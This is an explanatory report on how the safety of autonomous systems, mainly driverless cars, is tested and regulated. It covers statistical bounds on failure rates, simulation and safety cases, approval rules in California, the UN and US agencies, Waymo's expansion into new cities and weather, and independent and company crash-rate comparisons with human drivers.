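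In war, an adapting enemy breaks the same assumption, often faster. If a target-recognition system finds 300 out of 300 camouflaged vehicles in a test, the upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate holds only for that camouflage. Once the enemy changes it, the number of relevant trials may drop to zero. A change of location can break the assumption even without an enemy. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would not work well on images of Russia or Germany.

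Software updates break the second assumption. If a fleet drives 40 million miles a year and gets new software every three months, each version drives only 10 million miles. Even if no one dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 30 per 100 million miles, about 28 times the human rate. Adding up the miles of all versions gives a much lower bound, but this assumes that no update made the car worse. That is hard to guarantee for retrained neural networks because of the underspecification that D'Amour's team found.

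Freezing the software would keep the earlier miles valid as evidence, but it would also leave every known fault in place. A company that discovers its cars entering closed lanes should fix the problem, even though the fixed system will differ slightly from the one that drove the earlier miles. Companies therefore need tests they can repeat on each new version much faster than they can collect real miles.

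### Simulation, staged tests and safety cases

Simulation is the fastest such test. Engineers can replay a recorded near miss thousands of times with the pedestrian walking faster, the sun lower or the road wetter, and run the whole set again after every update. It is also the only safe way to test many situations in which people could die.

Simulated results apply to the real world only to the extent that the simulator is accurate. Ten million simulated trips without a crash give an upper bound of 3 crashes per 10 million simulated trips. But if the simulator gets something important wrong in 1 real trip in 10,000, such as how spray from a truck affects the car's sensors, the real crash rate could be as high as about 1 in 10,000. Simulating more trips wouldn't reveal this.

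Staged tests use real vehicles and sensors without the long wait for rare events. A car that meets a situation once in 50,000 miles would need to drive about 15 million miles to meet it 300 times, but a team on a closed track could set it up 300 times in a few weeks. If the car handled it correctly every time, the upper bound on its rate of mishandling would be about 1%. In the earlier example, that would cut the fault's contribution from 0.02 injuries per million miles to at most 0.0002.

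This works only if the 300 tests vary as much as the real situation does. If the cones always stand in the same places, the team has mostly tested one arrangement 300 times. A test also stops being independent evidence once engineers have trained the system on it, because the system may pass by having learned that particular test.

To estimate overall risk from individual tests, engineers have to multiply the frequency of each situation by the chance that the car mishandles it and by the harm expected if it does, then add up the results. The total leaves out any situation they haven't listed, however dangerous. Statisticians can estimate how often such situations come up. A method I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If a fleet has recorded 2,000 unusual encounters, 100 of which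 were the only one of their kind, then about 5% of its next unusual encounters should be of a kind it has never met. This estimate depends on how finely engineers divide the encounters into kinds, and it doesn't predict how the car will behave in the new ones.

A safety case brings these kinds of evidence together. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines it as a manufacturer's "structured argument, supported by a body of relevant evidence", that a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. For instance, a company might claim that its cars can deal safely with roadworks. It might support this claim by using track tests to show that the cars recognize cones and signs, simulations to show that they stop when a path is unclear, and records of response times to show that a remote worker can then help them.

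The main advantage of a safety case is that other people can see what its conclusion rests on and look for weak points. If cars in service fail to recognize a road closure, the company and the regulator know which claim was wrong. A safety case can also list assumptions about weather, traffic or software versions, so that someone notices when they stop being true. The drawback is that the manufacturer writes it, chooses much of the evidence and has a strong interest in the conclusion. A long safety case can also contain much good evidence about familiar conditions and very little about unfamiliar ones.

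Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain even with methods like these. They recommended pilot programmes and regulations designed from the start to change as evidence comes in.

### What approving bodies ask for

None of the approval systems below sets a maximum failure rate for unfamiliar conditions. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the United Nations regulation on automated driving come closest to requiring tests in such conditions. California's rules rely more on the company's own account, and US federal vehicle rules don't require such tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) focuses on the use for which a company wants to sell a medical device.

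Under the rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. The California DMV requires at least 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury give an upper bound of 60 injuries per million miles, about 78 times the human rate. An average human driver would have a 96% chance of driving that far without injuring anyone. The minimum mileage is therefore enough to expose gross faults but not to show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

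Much of the evidence must therefore come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* makes approval depend on whether the system poses an "unreasonable risk", but sets no numerical threshold. The test miles must cover the intended operating conditions. For conditions outside these, the company must describe how the car will react, for example by stopping away from traffic. Under the state's definition of a safety case, the description of testing "may include" how the company covers "known unsafe and unknown unsafe scenarios". That wording allows evidence about unforeseen situations but doesn't clearly require it.

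A company needs a new approval before it adds a geographic area or a type of road, raises the maximum speed by more than 15 miles per hour, or removes a restriction such as one on bad weather. It must also update its safety case and drive at least 25,000 more test miles. Software updates are not on this list unless they bring one of these changes, so California checks changes in driving conditions more closely than changes in the system itself. The state can also restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", the term it used when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Robotaxi companies must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

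In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles and their equipment, such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. An automated system does not have to pass a federal driving test before sale. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new vehicle designs, including those with automated driving.

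NHTSA relies heavily on evidence from vehicles already in use. Companies must report certain crashes, but Teoh and colleagues point out that no national rule makes them report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage secret. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, with proposed chapters on safety cases, testing and roadworks. It is taking comments until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

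In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and trials on real roads to show that a system performs at least as well as a competent human driver. Countries that use the rules to approve vehicles will therefore consider more than test mileage. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring the system after approval.

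The rules rely more on safety cases, company safety management and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to a March 2026 session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). An advantage for generalization is that a company can't simply train its car to pass a fixed set of tests. But this approach leaves a lot to the judgment of the manufacturer and the approving authority. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers choose how to compare their system with a "competent and careful" driver, as long as they explain their method. Two authorities could then reach different conclusions about similar cars.

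The regulation does require manufacturers to consider more than ordinary traffic. According to the law firm Shoosmiths, a system must respond appropriately to normal, critical and failure scenarios within its operating conditions. As quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, the regulation also requires the manufacturer to explain how its chosen scenarios cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" the system will meet. This wording clearly covers roadworks and snow in a northern city, but it leaves unforeseeable situations to the car's fallback and later monitoring.

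Some details of the rules are still open. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether they need special provisions for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. It is harder to make a safety case for such a model, because engineers can test the recognition of cones separately from the decision to stop more easily in a system built from parts. The Netherlands has suggested regulating how companies manage their AI, including how they control changes, so that authorities don't have to repeat the approval for every model update.

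The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires tests to show that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use feasible countermeasures. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons doesn't say how many trials are enough or what failure rate is acceptable. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials make that judgement before formal development and again before the weapon enters service, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive their review in cases of urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone with terminal guidance whose operator selects the target, don't need this review. The update that the White House ordered in 2026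 could change these requirements. ARI wants Congress to go further and require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, including a standard document that lists a system's tests, known failures and appropriate uses.

The FDA often lets a company sell a surgical robot in the United States if the company shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route known as 510(k). The da Vinci robots entered the market this way, with a surgeon in control. A robot that operated on soft tissue by itself would have no close equivalent. It would probably need either De Novo classification, which is for new devices of low to moderate risk, or premarket approval, the most demanding route, which usually involves clinical trials. A company also generally needs the FDA's permission before testing a high-risk device on patients.

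The evidence has to support a stated use, such as a certain operation on a certain group of patients. But a surgeon can't always tell in advance whether a patient belongs to that group. A trial might exclude people with severe inflammation or unusual anatomy, and the surgeon may discover either only after the operation has begun. Approval for the stated use would then be little help in predicting how the robot will behave during the rest of the operation.

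The FDA is more specific than the road regulators about the evidence a software update needs. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided they pass the agreed tests and stay within the device's intended use. For example, a company could use such a plan to retrain a bile duct recognition system on images from more hospitals. It couldn't use the plan to extend the system from gallbladder surgery to a different operation, because that would be a new use and need new evidence.

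## How driverless cars are extended to new cities, roads and weather

Under California's rules, a company needs a new approval before its driverless cars enter another area or use another type of road. The amount of engineering required depends on how much of the driving software works there unchanged.

### One second of driving

Suppose a driverless taxi is coming up behind a cyclist on a city street. A parked van blocks part of the lane ahead, and there is an oncoming car. The software has to identify what is around the taxi, predict what the cyclist and the other car will do, choose a path, and check that it is safe. At 30 miles per hour, the taxi covers about 13 metres in a second, so the software repeats this process many times a second.

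Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes three types of sensor on the company's cars. Cameras read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects with laser pulses. Radar measures their speed, and it still works in heavy rain, fog or dust, which can block a camera's view. Each car also carries a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights, which Waymo treats as another input alongside the sensors. The map helps most in poor visibility and at complicated junctions. It also frees computing capacity for things that no map shows, such as a parked van.

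Perception software combines these inputs into a description of the scene, including the position and speed of the cyclist. Prediction software estimates that the cyclist will probably swing out around the van but might stop behind it. Planning software looks for a maneuver that works in both cases, such as slowing down to let the cyclist go first.

Early driverless cars used separate programs for jobs such as perception and planning, but Waymo has merged many of these programs into fewer, larger neural networks. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), engineers can train the whole chain together, so a bad plan during training leads to adjustments in perception too. The system still produces an explicit intermediate list of objects and lanes that other software can inspect. A slower model that combines vision and language adds hints about rare scenes, such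 as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane.

Before the taxi follows a planned path, separate software checks the path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block it. Waymo says this software is also AI-based, so it too may miss certain kinds of problems.

In a typical system of this kind, the work divides roughly like this:

| Step | Learned from data | Written by engineers | Changes with the place |
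|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensing** | Little | Calibration, cleaning routines | Glare, spray, snow on the sensors |
| **Map** | Software that spots changes in the road | Which features the map records | Nearly everything in it |
| **Perception** | What vehicles, people and signs look like | The categories of object | Signs, vehicle types, police uniforms |
| **Prediction** | How road users tend to move | Little | Local driving habits, the side of the road people drive on |
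| **Planning** | Which paths suit which scenes | The goals that training rewards | Traffic rules and customs |
| **Checks** | Parts of the checking software | Physical limits, traffic laws | The laws, and the grip of the road |

Learned models do most of the processing between a driverless car's sensors and its planned path, and they can perform worse in a new city where conditions differ from their training data. A detailed map reduces this risk by giving the car accurate information about streets it has never driven on, but engineers have to make a new map for each place.

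### Entering a new city

Waymo took about a year to expand into Denver. The company announced the move in September 2025, and people then drove its cars around the city to map the streets, The Colorado Sun reported. The next stage is supervised driving, in which the software drives and a specialist sits behind the wheel. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) explains that the company compares this driving with a baseline from its existing service and looks for local peculiarities. If necessary, engineers adjust the software and retest it on the road and in simulation, partly in scenes built from recordings of real streets.

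In July 2026, ten months after arriving in Denver, Waymo said its cars would drive there without a specialist "in a matter of weeks" (Metzger, *No-mo drivers*, 2026). Only employees could ride at first. On September 1, Waymo opened rides to a selected group of the public and planned to add more riders gradually (Prentzel, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, 2026). San Diego and Tampa opened the same day, and by mid-October anyone there could book a ride.

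The company is now repeating these steps quickly. Fast Company's *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities* (2025) reports that the company's service was open to everyone in five metropolitan areas in November 2025. The company was also preparing to open in five more cities, and in most of them, about six months passed between the first supervised drives and the announcement of driverless ones. A year later, it ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas.

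Waymo says that its software needs fewer local adjustments with each new city. Its fast expansion fits this claim, but could also come from a larger staff, more money or greater confidence. Better evidence would be the number of mistakes the unadjusted software makes during its first weeks in each new city. Waymo appears to collect this information when it compares a new city with its baseline, but "Safe, Routine, Ready" does not report the results.

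The service also covers less ground than the number of cities suggests. In October 2026, the Las Vegas service area was only 24 square miles. Later that month, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five of its existing markets, so much of its growth is into neighbouring districts, where the streets probably resemble those its cars already use. All 15 metropolitan areas are in the United States, where people drive on the right and signs are mostly standard. The company's published crash comparison covers only five of them.

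### Freeways

A freeway has no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, but the software has to recognize a closed lane from much farther away than in the city. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers 29 metres in a second, and it needs more than 60 metres to stop on a dry road even after the brakes are fully on.

Waymo's cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025, Paoletto reports. Waymo still had to halt these rides twice in 2026, the second time after a state ban, according to Potter. The years of testing didn't establish how the cars would behave in construction zones. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency scenes. In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car.

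Waymo paused freeway rides outside California too, which makes sense because its cars run much the same software everywhere, so a weakness found near San Francisco may well exist in Miami.

### Snow and storms

Snow affects several parts of the system at once. It can hide lane markings and cover sensors, and it makes roads slippery. Once the brakes are fully on, the shortest possible stopping distance on a level road is:

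d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance is about 13 metres on a dry road with a μ of 0.7, and more than 90 metres on ice with a μ of 0.1. So a hand-written rule that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see applies in Denver as well as in Phoenix. But the car will choose a safe speed only if its software has recognized the ice.

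Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes software that distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and slows the car when it detects poor grip. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall. Its engineers also test skids on closed tracks and simulate rare events, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025.

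Denver is the first real test of this work in commercial service. The city averages about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's list, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. When the Denver service opened, Waymo didn't say whether the cars would carry passengers in snow. The cars had also had little chance to drive in snow there, because the winter of 2025–26 was Denver's hottest and driest in nearly a century, as Metzger reported. The launch is therefore evidence that the cars can handle Denver's streets, but it doesn't yet show that they can drive there through a typical winter.

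People can also enforce weather limits by stopping the service in advance. Waymo suspended its Bay Area rides on November 18, 2026, because of heavy rain and flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). It paused them again from November 23, ahead of more storms and unusually high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, so the second pause doesn't show that the cars would have failed, but keeping them parked during the worst storms also provides no evidence of how they would drive in them.

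In the European Union, weather limits are part of the operating conditions that a regulator approves, and a car must bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches them. These rules would apply to the service Waymo hopes to start in Munich by late 2027.

### Driving without a detailed map

Tesla and the British company Wayve want their systems to drive anywhere without a detailed map. Both train large neural networks to turn sensor data (mainly camera images in Tesla's case) into driving decisions.

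If this works, a company can enter a new city without mapping it first, and an outdated map can't mislead the car. Tesla can also collect recordings from its customers' cars, which drive on many more kinds of road than a taxi fleet in 15 metropolitan areas. That could be an advantage, since Xing's team found that robots need more varied data, not just more data, to avoid learning shortcuts.

The drawback is that the car has to work out everything, including the layout of a junction hidden by a truck or snow, from what it can sense at that moment. Waymo also objects to relying on a single network for the whole driving task, because engineers can't easily see why it made a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models "still hallucinate" and that a car can't undo its mistakes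 by starting again. Waymo describes improving a driver-assistance system in the hope of reaching full autonomy as a "false summit". Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* interprets this as a criticism of Tesla.

Waymo is a competitor, so it has an interest in this argument. The argument also combines two separate choices. A company could give a single large network a detailed map, or add independent safety checks to a system without a map.

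Tesla's customers already use its driver-assistance system across much of North America, and in 2025 Wayve drove its cars through dozens of cities on three continents. In both cases, a person at the wheel supervised. These drives show that the systems can handle many kinds of places, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably they do so. Suppose a car drives 20 miles in each of 100 unfamiliar cities and its supervisor never has to intervene. By the rule of three, the car might still need an intervention as often as once in about 670 miles. By RAND's figures, human drivers have one reported crash in about 530,000 miles. Most interventions don't prevent a crash, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but 2,000 miles is far too short a distance to show that the car could manage alone.

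Intervention rates are also hard to compare between companies, because they depend on how cautious the supervisors are and which streets the company chooses. A more informative test would use the same software version and the same supervisors on routes of similar difficulty in a familiar city and an unfamiliar one.

In late 2025, Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin was invitation-only and had a safety operator in a front seat, according to California Insider's *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona*. In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the first Austin rides without an operator. Removing the operator is an important step, but it is mainly evidence about Austin. To show that a system can drive anywhere, a company would have to remove the operator in many places without preparing for each one.

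### Training in one city and testing in another

Researchers can study transfer between cities more directly by controlling which places a system learns from. They often use nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from Boston and Singapore. The two cities look different, and people in Singapore drive on the left. The standard test uses both cities for training and testing, so it doesn't measure transfer between them.

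In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), researchers trained a system called SparseDrive only on data from Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore. They measured how far its planned path was from the human driver's and how often the planned path would have hit something. They also tried a method that adjusts the system during use, without correct answers from Singapore to learn from.

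| Test area | Path error | Path error with adjustment | Collision rate | Collision rate with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled in Singapore, and the adjustment removed 10% to 36% of the increase. The collision rate rose by a factor of 10 to 51, but these ratios are unreliable because the Boston rate is based on very few collisions.

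Some of the difference may also arise because the Singapore districts are harder to drive in, not because they are unfamiliar. To separate the two, *CityGen* (2026) proposes training one system on Singapore alone and another on Singapore and Boston, then testing both in Boston. Since both systems are tested on the same streets, a gap between their scores comes from the training data.

A system may be able to adapt to a new city without recordings of people driving there. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapted a system trained in Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, using a reward for good driving instead of local examples to copy. The adapted system did substantially better than the original in both cities, and the researchers didn't have to change the reward or other settings between them. This supports the idea that one method can work in many places,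 as Waymo says its own does, but it also shows that the original system had plenty of room for improvement there.

### Recorded and interactive tests

The Singapore test measured path errors on recorded drives. In an open-loop test like this, the system plans a path for each recorded scene, but its plan doesn't affect the next scene, which starts from where the human driver went.

Open-loop testing can make a dangerous system look better than a safe one. A planner that steers 10 centimetres too far to the left every second and never corrects itself would show an error of only 10 centimetres each second, because the test keeps putting it back in the right place. On a real road, it would be a metre off course after ten seconds. A planner that wanders by up to 30 centimetres but always steers back toward the middle of the lane would be safer, yet its score could be three times worse.

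A planner can also get a good open-loop score without detecting what is on the road. *RoCA* (2025) lists results for AD-MLP, a simple planner that uses information about the car's own movement and no camera images. Its average path error on the nuScenes dataset was 0.66 metres, the same as that of PARA-Drive, which does use them. Much of the dataset is ordinary driving, in which a car can often just continue as before. On a more demanding selection of scenes, AD-MLP's planned paths led to collisions 1.40% of the time, compared with 0.24% for PARA-Drive.

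Letting the simulated car move freely through a recorded scene solves only part of the problem, because the other vehicles still repeat what they did in the recording. If the car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the vehicle behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down. In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what happens next, including how other road users react.

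*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) used a closed-loop simulator to compare three driving systems trained in one town and tested in four others. On average, they completed 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks in the new towns. The system with the lowest success rate also had the mildest collisions, at an average of about 5 kilometres per hour, compared with about 11 for the other two. All three struggled most in a town with large highways and one with roads on several levels. The results show how poorly training in a single town can transfer, but they are weak evidence about companies like Waymo, whose training data come from many cities.

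Waymo relies heavily on closed-loop simulation and has run tens of billions of simulated miles. A program called the Critic flags bad driving in simulation and on real roads, so that Waymo doesn't rely on the driving software to evaluate itself. But Waymo built the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying AI model. If that model represents some kind of roadworks badly, the simulator may produce unrealistic roadworks, the car may handle them wrongly, and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Real driving is a more independent check, and Waymo says that driverless operation reveals situations that simulations and supervised drives can miss.

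## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

Waymo is the only American operator that has driven enough driverless miles, and published enough about them, for researchers to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. The most detailed independent comparison is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's own figures cover more than five times as many miles and show larger reductions.

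### How the insurance institute counted crashes

During the study period, from July 2021 to December 2024, companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact between an automated car and something else. Human drivers report much less. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

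Teoh's team began with 1,692 federal records from all companies. They removed many duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as driving over small debris. This left 736 incidents. The three researchers read the company's written account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree, and they discussed the incidents where no two did. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

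The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on which incidents the researchers judged reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 incidents in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas covered about 222 billion miles and had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million, so counting every Waymo incident would make its rate almost twice theirs. Counting only the 64 reportable crashes, Waymo's rate is 1.28 per million, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction relative to human drivers is 60% to 75%. For the two rates to be equal, the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss about 139 of the other 308 incidents, which seems very unlikely.

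A later study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), suggests how large the error could be. It used a language model to apply a similar test to the same kind of federal records. The model classified 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for Teoh's team. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%.

The results differ between cities:

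| City | Driverless miles | Reportable Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

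The Austin result provides almost no evidence either way, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from about 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The San Francisco result is more informative but still imprecise, with an interval from roughly 4% to 58% lower. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than human drivers did, but this barely affects the total. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives an overall reduction of 67%.

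Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance. The 81% reduction in injury crashes has an interval from 68% to 89%. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high.

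### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers have published several comparisons in scientific journals. The largest, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and divided crashes into eleven types. According to Jang's summary, crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly.

Waymo now updates these figures regularly. The newest update, which Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reported in September, covers 271.3 million miles through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had.

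The last figure implies only about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If we treat the human rate as exactly known, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as unknown until it gets the police report. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

For injuries of any severity, there are enough crashes to compare types:

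| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
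| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end crashes. This fits what Teoh's team found, that other drivers usually cause the impact. Careful driving can do less to prevent crashes that other drivers cause.

### How the human benchmark works

To calculate the crash rate for human drivers, Waymo takes police crash records from the counties where it operates and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because one crash usually involves more than one vehicle. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a company's crashed cars with the number of crashes would make its cars look much worse than they are.

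Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive:

Human benchmark = Σ w(i) · c(i) / m(i)

Here w(i) is the share of Waymo's miles in area i, c(i) is the number of human-driven vehicles that crashed there, and m(i) is the number of miles people drove there. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. Their overall rate is 2.8. If a taxi fleet drives 70% of its miles in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 4.8. A fleet with 1.2 crashes per million miles would be 75% below the adjusted benchmark, compared with 57% below the overall human rate.

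The adjustment is reasonable, since dense streets are riskier for everyone, but it has a large effect on the results. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh's team found a human rate of 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, which multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5. Much of the remaining gap probably exists because the institute's human data include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city.

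Even with the numbers least favourable to Waymo, its injury crash rate is 55% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's own count, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, includes minor injuries that Teoh's team left out. The institute's human rate across all four cities, 1.49, isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. The periods and areas don't match exactly, but the choice of benchmark seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

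Several other differences are harder to adjust for:

- **Speed.** Nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes in the institute's study were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. If Waymo drives more on slow streets, its crashes will tend to be less severe for that reason alone.
- **Time of day.** Human drivers crash more often late at night, but the mileage data don't show when people drive. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% for people. Waymo may do more of its driving at night, which would make the benchmark too strict, or its cars may do relatively worse in the dark.
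- **Vehicle age.** Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, and many new cars brake automatically in an emergency. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that allowed for this. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so vehicle age seems to explain little.

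### What the critics object to

About half of the driverless Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang estimated this effect for driverless cars from all companies. Among the more severe crashes, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. For driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, though they don't explain why driverless cars crash less. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by 82% too.

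Another concern is that much of the evidence comes from Waymo itself. The law requires Waymo to report crashes, and researchers can download its crash list and mileage, but nobody outside the company measures the miles. Companies also write the accounts that Teoh's team read. Jang found that the written account didn't mention the airbag in at least 20 of 112 crashes in which one deployed. Teoh's team avoided this problem by also checking the airbag entry on the federal form, but an account can leave out other facts that the form has no entry for.

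Quartz (2026) reports that some analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare to judge. The first objection limits the result to those roads but doesn't make it wrong there. Waymo largely accepts the second, and doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths. The human rate in the institute's study implies about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, too few to measure any but a very large difference.

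The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The comparison shows that replacing average human driving with Waymo's would almost certainly reduce crashes on these streets, but not whether Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person, who is closer to the UN's standard of a competent human driver. Waymo has made that comparison in simulated conflicts, but sober, attentive drivers have no known crash rate because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

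Finally, a car that blocks an ambulance without touching anything adds nothing to the crash rate.

### Freeways

Waymo's newer comparison and the institute's study both leave out freeways, so their figures can't help assess California's freeway ban. Waymo says it left them out because it doesn't yet have enough freeway miles.

Waymo's overall advantage would probably be smaller on freeways than in the city, even if its cars were exactly as good at avoiding each type of crash. Crashes at intersections and with pedestrians and cyclists account for about 63% of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided, and these are rare on freeways. Rear-end crashes, which can happen on any freeway, showed the smallest reduction in the table. Waymo's cars might also be worse at avoiding some types of crash on freeways, because speeds are higher and the car has to react to things farther away.

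### Other companies

A company's crash count is hard to interpret without its mileage. Teoh's team found 10 reportable crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including some with a person supervising. That would be about two and a half times the human rate if Zoox's cars had driven 1 million miles, but about a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million. Teoh's team recommends requiring companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

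The available mileage data suggest that Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco by Waymo, over about 1 million miles, and General Motors' Cruise, over about 750,000. Cruise had the higher crash rate. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

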